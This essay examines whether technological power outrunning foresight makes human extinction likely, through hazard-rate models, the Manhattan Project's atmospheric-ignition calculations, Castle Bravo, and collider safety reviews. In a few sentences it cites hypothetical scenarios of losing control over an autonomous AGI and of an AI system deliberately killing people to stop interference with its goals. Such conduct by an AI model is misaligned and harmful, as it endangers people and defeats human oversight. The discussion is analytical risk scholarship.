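# Whether capability without foresight makes technological civilisations vulnerable to extinction

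## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A civilisation's power to change the world through technology may grow faster than its ability to predict the effects, and it could then destroy itself without meaning to. Researchers study this possibility as an existential risk, meaning one that could end human history or permanently cripple it. The philosopher Hans Jonas put the gap between power and prediction at the centre of his ethics in 1979, and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), names foresight among the things humanity lacks.

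The worry depends on the fairly recent idea that a species can die out. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, point out that scientists largely denied this until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Agreement on a mechanism that could kill off humanity, other than the slow running-down of the universe, came only in the second half of the twentieth century, after people had built one of the candidates.

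### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that the gap between capability and foresight adds some risk of extinction to the natural risk. The strong form is that the gap makes extinction the default outcome unless a civilisation takes unusual steps to prevent it. One credible route from an unforeseen effect to extinction would establish the weak form, even if extinction by that route were unlikely. The strong form needs very different evidence, because it covers the whole history of technology and perhaps any species that develops technology.

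*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) comes close to stating the strong form of the claim without qualification. It says that horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years and survived four mass extinctions without ever endangering themselves, whereas humans went very quickly from technology that sustains a civilisation to technology that could end one. The paper concludes that if this pattern holds for intelligent species in general, general intelligence is "systematically self-undermining". The conclusion depends mostly on that condition, since human history is only one case and has not ended. The argument also concerns the *capacity* for self-destruction, and leaves open whether a mistake, a quarrel or a deliberate attack would trigger it.

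The weak form can be easier to meet than it looks, depending on what "risk" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counted the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts it because he thinks a risk is real, in the only sense that can guide a decision, if the people deciding cannot rule the outcome out on the best knowledge they have. On that reading, almost any venture into unknown physics or biology adds some risk, and the useful question is how much it adds.

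### The terms

Capability here means the power to change the world through technology, measured by the largest effect an actor (a person, company or state) can cause. Foresight is the ability to anticipate the consequences of an action early enough to change it. A correct prediction is of little use if it comes after a chemical or an organism has been released. The gap is the difference between how far our actions reach and how far we can predict their effects. We can ask whether there are actions whose worst effects the people taking them cannot predict, but we cannot calculate the size of the gap, because capability and foresight have no common unit.

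To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of places they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes both human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the two differ. Humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. Some outcomes that people survive might also be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that reduces humanity to subsistence with no return of advanced technology, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent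 control of the world. Showing that such outcomes are likely would not show that extinction is likely.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided it has not happened before. Writing δ for the hazard rate, the probability of surviving until time *t* is

$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \delta(s)\,ds}$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole stretch is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses the same relation. A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century and 63 per cent in a thousand years. For comparison, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, from the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes threaten extinction with a probability below 1 in 870,000 per year. A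 man-made hazard could therefore look small by everyday standards and still be hundreds of times the natural one. (The natural figure may be too comforting. It takes no account of how natural shocks would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.)

### Five premises

The strong form needs all of the following.

1. Human power reaches the scale of the whole species.
2. People fail to anticipate some effects of new technology in time.
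3. Some of those effects would kill everyone.
4. Nobody gets a second try.
5. The hazard rate does not fall fast enough for lasting survival.

A technology can affect everyone on Earth without being able to kill everyone. Burning fossil fuels has changed the atmosphere over every inhabited place, yet ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and others consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because estimates of their effects differ. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun; another expects much less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much more vulnerable to later threats. The review ties extinction most directly to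 loss of control over an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that acts autonomously and plans better than humans.

Examples of unforeseen side effects are easy to find. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) cites asbestos and fossil fuels, which people burned on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones. None of these came close to causing human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that hidden dangers in widespread activities have caused real harm but have never threatened extinction.

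So a good deal hangs on the step from "unforeseen" to "lethal to everyone". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues break it into three barriers. Let *c* be the probability that a given danger causes a catastrophe at all, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The danger's total probability of causing extinction is

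$$p = c \times g \times e$$

If *c*, *g* and *e* are each one in ten, *p* is one in a thousand. Poor foresight clearly raises *c*, since people do not guard against what they have not imagined. It can also raise *g*, because a danger that nobody recognises has longer to spread before anyone responds. Its effect on *e* is less obvious. To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe must reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a well-stocked shelter. It can be everywhere, like a deadly enough toxin dispersed through the atmosphere, or it can travel with people, like a disease with a long incubation period. Alternatively, someone can hunt down the survivors. An accident has no such intent, which seems to limit unintended side effects to the first two routes, or to the slower one of ruining the environment that people live in. The exception among the authors' examples is an AI system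 whose rapid learning nobody foresaw and which then deliberately kills people to stop them interfering with its goals.

The claim that nobody gets a second try is a truism if it means only that extinct species do not learn. Bostrom draws the practical conclusion that trial and error, the way people have managed fires, epidemics and industrial accidents, cannot work for existential risks, so society must anticipate new threats and pay to prevent them. This follows only if there will also be no useful warning, no smaller accident of the same kind and no early stage at which people could still intervene. Bostrom concedes that small meteor impacts teach us something about large ones, but finds no precedent for most of the serious risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that dangers which grow in many steps, as an epidemic does, usually leave more chances to respond than dangers which arrive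 at full size. Much of the later argument depends on the factual question of how often a civilisation can make its mistakes on a small scale first.

The premise about the hazard rate turns some risk into near-certain extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of the problem, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that long-term survival is possible only if cumulative hazard is finite. Any constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity. *Survival Strategies* (2008) makes the same point with yearly odds, then shows that permanent survival is possible if the hazard shrinks fast enough. If the chance of surviving the first year is *p*, and the hazard each year is a fraction *b* of the year before, the total hazard over all time equals 1/(1 − *b*) years at the starting level. With *p* at 99 per cent and the hazard shrinking by 1 per cent a year, the total equals 100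 years at the starting level, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 37 per cent. If the hazard shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the total equals ten years and the chance is about 90 per cent.

The hazard must also fall fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. If it falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, the total still grows without limit, though very slowly. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures cut the hazard in proportion to (1 + *t*)^(−2) while advancing technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)^k. If *k* is below 1, cumulative hazard is finite and a civilisation may last. If *k* is 1 or more, catastrophe is eventually certain, even though safety measures keep improving.

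Extinction "in the end" could still be a long way off. At a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the odds of having survived fall to even after about 690 years, and at a hundredth of that risk, after about 69,000. Anyone who calls extinction the default outcome should therefore say by when. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that where dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk, by bringing technical fixes sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. The second effect works only if those in charge spend the money.

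The claim also requires that the hazard that fails to fall come from the gap between capability and foresight. A civilisation that predicted everything perfectly and went to war anyway would also have a hazard rate that stayed high, but better prediction would not lower it.

### What counts as a failure of foresight

People use "lack of foresight" for at least four things.

| What went wrong | Example | Failure of foresight in the strict sense? |
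| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody thought of the danger | Builders used asbestos widely before they learned that it damaged health | Yes |
| People considered the danger and misjudged it | Early warnings about nuclear war centred on fallout; by the early 1980s some scientists thought soot from burning cities the greater threat | Yes |
| People knew of the danger and did not take it to heart | Governments had years of warnings about a respiratory pandemic before COVID-19, and many still stocked too few masks | No |
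| People knew of the danger and could not coordinate to prevent it | The United States and the Soviet Union ran a nuclear arms race that observers had predicted | No |

We can separate them by asking whether an accurate forecast, given a few years early, would have been news to the people involved. It would have been news to the users of asbestos, and a sound calculation of the soot would have been news to those who were worrying about fallout. The governments that ran short of masks already had something like the forecast, as did the two superpowers.

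The sociologist Robert Merton would draw the line elsewhere. In a 1936 paper that founded the study of unintended consequences, he listed the reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions will do. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) gives the list, which includes ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", where people want the intended result so badly that they do not consider the others. This becomes a lack of foresight in the strict sense when the wanting stops people from looking at all. Someone who has read the warning and ignored it is in a different position, and would probably ignore a better forecast too. Bostrom suspects that existential risks invite this sort of neglect because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster.

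The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, instead sorts group failures by stage. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Only the first is a lack of foresight as defined here. Diamond's scheme also covers a case the table leaves out, in which everyone sees a danger and wants to stop it but nobody knows how.

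Coordination failures are the most important to distinguish from failures of foresight, because everyone involved may be predicting correctly. In Diamond's account of the tragedy of the commons, each fisherman correctly reasons that if he leaves a fish in the sea someone else will take it, and the stock collapses. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find the same structure in a model of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Governments face a related problem in funding safety. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, argues that states and markets are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction because safety is a global public good,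 which others enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, and because many of those who would benefit are not yet born.

A danger can also change kind as knowledge improves. Warming from fossil fuels began as something nobody had thought of and is now largely a coordination problem, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that remaining ignorance about the climate blurs the boundary between the two. Deliberate harm falls outside the table. A group that releases an engineered pathogen to kill people has predicted the effect quite well, so the case illustrates capability rather than a lack of foresight.

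What a historical case can be evidence for depends on these distinctions. The nuclear arms race shows that people will build up a danger they have foreseen, which supports the claim about the hazard rate but gives hardly any support to the idea that poor prediction drives it. A harmless experiment that everyone feared is a different kind of evidence. The following sections use cases of each kind to test the premises, starting in 1942, when physicists had to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

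## Calculating whether an experiment could end life, 1942–2010

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what a nuclear explosion would do to the air around it. The bomb would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and Teller wanted to use its heat to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a far larger weapon. The heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, and this would release more energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

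J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the matter with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The physicists had thought of the danger before they had the means to cause it. They still had to calculate whether it was real and decide how far to trust the calculation.

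### The nitrogen calculation

The fullest version of the calculation we have is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the report's reasoning. The three physicists asked whether a patch of burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it to its surroundings. If it always lost energy faster, the reaction would stop.

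For the gain, they took the most energetic likely reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and helium:

$$^{14}\text{N} + {}^{14}\text{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\text{Mg} + {}^{4}\text{He} + 17.7\ \text{MeV}$$

(An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for nuclear particles.) Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version they assumed that any two nuclei close enough to touch would react, whatever their speed. In another they allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion much rarer at low temperatures. They also concluded that hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean could not add much to the energy.

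The energy loss comes mainly from electrons. Fragments from each fusion collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the nuclei pass some of this energy to the electrons around them. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry their energy too far from the burning region to sustain the reaction.

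The "safety factor" is the ratio of the two rates:

$$F = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss to radiation}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

The reaction can spread only if *F* is below 1. The three found that *F* stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). They called this disquieting, and the margin does look thin for a risk to the atmosphere.

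The real margin was much wider. To keep enough of its energy, the burning patch would need a radius of about 57 metres, and heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The first bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. A larger fireball would also lose more energy through Compton scattering, in which X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and take energy from them. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this effect would provide "a further safety factor" even for bombs far larger than those then planned.

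Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still ended with doubts. They wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion, without being told directly why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed, and that bombs heat the air only to a few million degrees. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, examined what it would take to make a nuclear fire spread. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could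 sustain one under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as ours could burn, but only if ignited by the equivalent of a 20-million-megaton bomb. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device tested in 1961, released 50 megatons.

### What was known before the first test

LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, so it alone cannot establish what the physicists knew when they went ahead. Bethe had made an estimate in 1942, and Konopinski then worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the calculations had shown losses exceeding gains "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*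 quotes that history and Bethe's later view that ignition is "simply impossible".

Teller sounded less certain in October 1945. He wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to describe its risk as the smaller one. Fermi had taken bets before Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

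The most famous figure for the risk is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton apparently said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since LA-602 contains no estimate of probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. According to Nautilus, many quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear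 how much of an interview took place.

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected it in public. If so, the figure shows roughly what risk Compton thought acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany, but it is not evidence of how likely the atmosphere was to burn.

The case therefore gives little support to the idea that capability outruns foresight. The physicists thought of the danger three years before they could test it, and they correctly concluded that it was not real. Bostrom later used the case to illustrate a Type-0 vulnerability, his term for a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation, although in this case there was no such risk.

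### Castle Bravo

Bomb designers seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb eight years after LA-602. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15.

The designers had misjudged the lithium, which they combined with deuterium to make the fuel. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses easily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert, but a fast neutron can split it too, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the surrounding uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of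 the fishermen died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of experts failing in a hard science even though they knew the stakes were high. The designers understood the relevant theory but left a reaction out of their model. The yield was two and a half times the central prediction, and an error of that size in the rate of nitrogen fusion would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6.

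This comparison is a little unfair to LA-602. Its calculation used deliberately pessimistic numbers, while the designers of Castle Bravo tried to predict the most likely yield. Pessimistic numbers protect against measurement errors but much less against leaving out a process altogether, which is why the doubt about "some other" mode of burning was the right one to have. Castle Bravo was also a failure of foresight in the strict sense. It killed one person rather than everyone, and the designers learned about lithium-7 in time for the next bomb.

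### Colliders and cosmic rays

A similar question came up in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York that smashes gold nuclei together. In a magazine exchange, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the danger of black holes and called a different danger "not plausible". The press then took up the story. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the laboratory's director then asked four scientists, including Wilczek, to write a safety review.

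Three possible disasters were discussed. The collisions might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. If empty space (the vacuum) is not in its lowest-energy state, the collisions might be violent enough to tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or they might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would pull in nearby nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the planet.

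The review committee paid most attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identify four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last for some time, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and so could not grow. The committee considered each condition unlikely on theoretical grounds.

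They also argued from observation, as Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first done in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. Hut and Rees counted about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay would already have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 over its lifetime. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^−36 on the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay.

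The same argument from the Moon's survival is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because cosmic rays and colliders can produce them at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus in the Moon, the debris flies on at close to the speed of light and may break up or pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be nearly at rest and stay where it is.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the debris would be slow. Gas clouds would sweep up any slow strangelets and carry them into new stars, which would then explode. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, strangelets must be rare. This gave a limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's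 ten-year run. The argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage in a laboratory but decay before they can reach a star.

Jaffe and colleagues admitted that sufficiently strange assumptions could defeat both limits. They replied that such assumptions do not make a strangelet more likely at RHIC, and that the theoretical case was enough without the limits. I think this is fair, but it leaves the public depending on physicists' confidence in theory, which the observational argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

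### How small a limit is small?

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the reviewers described their numbers. The first version of the Brookhaven review described the limit from Dar and colleagues as 10^8 times stronger than safety required. But a limit that much weaker would be compatible with the Earth probably being destroyed within five years. That version also derived limits from the Moon's survival, one as high as about one in 10,000, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

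Kent later guessed how the mistake might have come about. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have suffered at least 10^4 such events, and its chance of having survived would be around e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. That seems overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC is *p*, the expected number of events on the Moon is 10^4 × *p*, and the chance that the Moon survives is

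$$e^{-10^4 p}$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this equals e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is very weak evidence against a catastrophe with a one-in-10,000 chance.

After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the reassuring phrases, improved its calculation by a factor of ten and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent complains that Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised case. He adds that these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) likewise says that flaws in the safety analysis do not imply that RHIC was likely to destroy anything.

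*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal study, describes how the arguments about black holes changed more than once. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two groups showed that, on certain assumptions about extra dimensions of space, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could make one. CERN answered in a 2003 review that the holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. A pioneer of the theory then questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

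Johnson sees signs that the reviewers were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. John Ellis, one of CERN's reviewers, told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. The history also fits a more charitable reading, that physicists found and fixed weaknesses in their own arguments. Either way, the 1999 assurance was wrong about what colliders could produce, and theorists discovered this before the machine was switched on.

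The new work was considerably better. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) explain why tiny black holes should decay almost instantly, then suppose that they don't. Most of the holes would carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or Sun, where they have evidently done no harm. Finally, they suppose that the holes are somehow both stable and neutral, and calculate how quickly one could grow.

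The answer depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its higher-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a hole would take longer to grow inside the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is above about 15 ångströms, holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral holes. Astronomers can see that such stars live for at least a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no distance at which a dangerous hole could exist. CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relies on this work to answer the problem of slow debris. It also estimates that the Earth has already undergone cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes.

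### Only survivors can look at the record

Arguments from survival are also subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. If collisions like these destroyed most planets within a few thousand years, anyone left to study the question would live on one of the lucky planets and would see a long history without disasters, just as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this bias undermined earlier limits on the risk and tried to calculate a limit free of it.

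For black holes and strangelets they used objects whose destruction we would have lived to see. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are older still. Vacuum decay needs a different method, because its effects travel at the speed of light and nobody could see them coming. Let τ be the average time before such an event destroys a given region, and let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* after the Big Bang. A region survives until *t* with probability e^(−*t*/τ), so the formation dates that observers find should follow

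$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom infer with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They combine this limit with the Brookhaven review's claim that natural events are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in colliders, and put the risk from colliders below 10^−12 a year.

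Kent disputed this too. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that if a danger strikes only planets that already exist, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence of how often the danger strikes. The factor e^(−*t*/τ) belongs in the formula only when the danger can also destroy a region before the planet forms, as vacuum decay would but black holes and asteroids would not. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for pointing out loopholes and use the Earth's late formation only for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection seems to me harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit to 10^−10 a year.

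*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to the Earth's past and concludes that selection effects erase or heavily skew what we can learn about catastrophes from the geological record. The reasoning also applies to technology. The fact that no experiment has yet killed everyone is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to record one that had. Accidents that leave survivors and events on other planets are much less prone to this bias, so they are better evidence of whether a civilisation's foresight is adequate than its unbroken survival is.

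### When the safety argument is wrong

RHIC ran for five years before anyone noticed the selection effect in its safety case. Ord and colleagues take this as an example of a general problem, the chance that the argument itself is flawed, which I will call argument error.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If *X* happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

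$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and } \neg A)$$

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of *X* once there:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning holds. Suppose it gives one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound the chance of disaster is again one in a thousand. Then

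$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The same applies to Bethe's statement that ignition was impossible, which sets P(*X*|*A*) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged.

How often are arguments unsound? Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds:

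| Part of the argument | What it covers | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | General background knowledge | Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it |
| Model | The theory applied to a particular case | Castle Bravo's designers left out the splitting of lithium-7 |
| Calculation | The arithmetic and the computer code | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric |

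With *T*, *M* and *C* standing for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and assuming that slips in arithmetic do not depend on the other two,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

Evidence on error rates is patchy. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Complicated arguments have more steps at which mistakes can occur. The paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about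 0.3 per cent, far more than the risk they were trying to exclude.

None of these figures comes from safety reviews of dangerous experiments, which probably get more checking than an ordinary paper, but checking does not catch everything. In 2007 a magnet assembly for the LHC burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Johnson reports that four engineering reviews had missed the error.

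The least certain number in the formula is P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of disaster given a bad argument. An argument can be wrong and its conclusion still true. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that RHIC was safe, and the risk still looked tiny after they corrected it. In the example above, the figure of one in a million depends on the assumption that disaster is a million times more likely when the argument fails. If a flawed argument left the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion too. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use, and say that nobody should therefore assume a very low one without justifying it. That puts the burden of proof on the people running the experiment. Whether it belongs there depends a good deal on whether anyone has described a plausible way for the disaster to happen.

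When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, allowing for error in its argument will nearly always raise the estimate, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For the same reason, allowing for error will nearly always lower an estimate that is close to certainty. The objection that a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger is right only for ordinary risks.

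Others object that the reasoning would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the risk in their example is still 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

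The second term can also be reduced. Adding an argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses makes it smaller, which is why the layered case by Giddings and Mangano is much stronger than any of its parts. Separate teams can repeat the calculations, and one team can try to refute the conclusion. Kent had already recommended a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he pointed out that scientists happily ignore possibilities of one in 100 in everyday work, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the planet is at stake.

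### What probability should stop an experiment

This leaves open how much risk is too much. One way to compare the risks is to multiply each probability by the number of people alive, which gives the expected number of deaths. This is ordinary practice in risk analysis, though De Rújula called it "absurd" when Kent applied it to his result. The limit of 2 × 10^−8 for RHIC corresponds to up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

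Kent's own proposal begins with British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it falls below one in a million. The accidents covered would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling the limit to all of humanity lowers it to about 10^−15 a year, and counting the people who would otherwise live in the next billion years lowers it to 10^−22. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that asteroid impacts may be avoidable.

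The philosopher Huw Price suggests a much looser limit in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He was responding to commentators who dismissed the idea that AI could threaten human survival, but the principle is general. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers one in 10 million as "a very crude upper bound" on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

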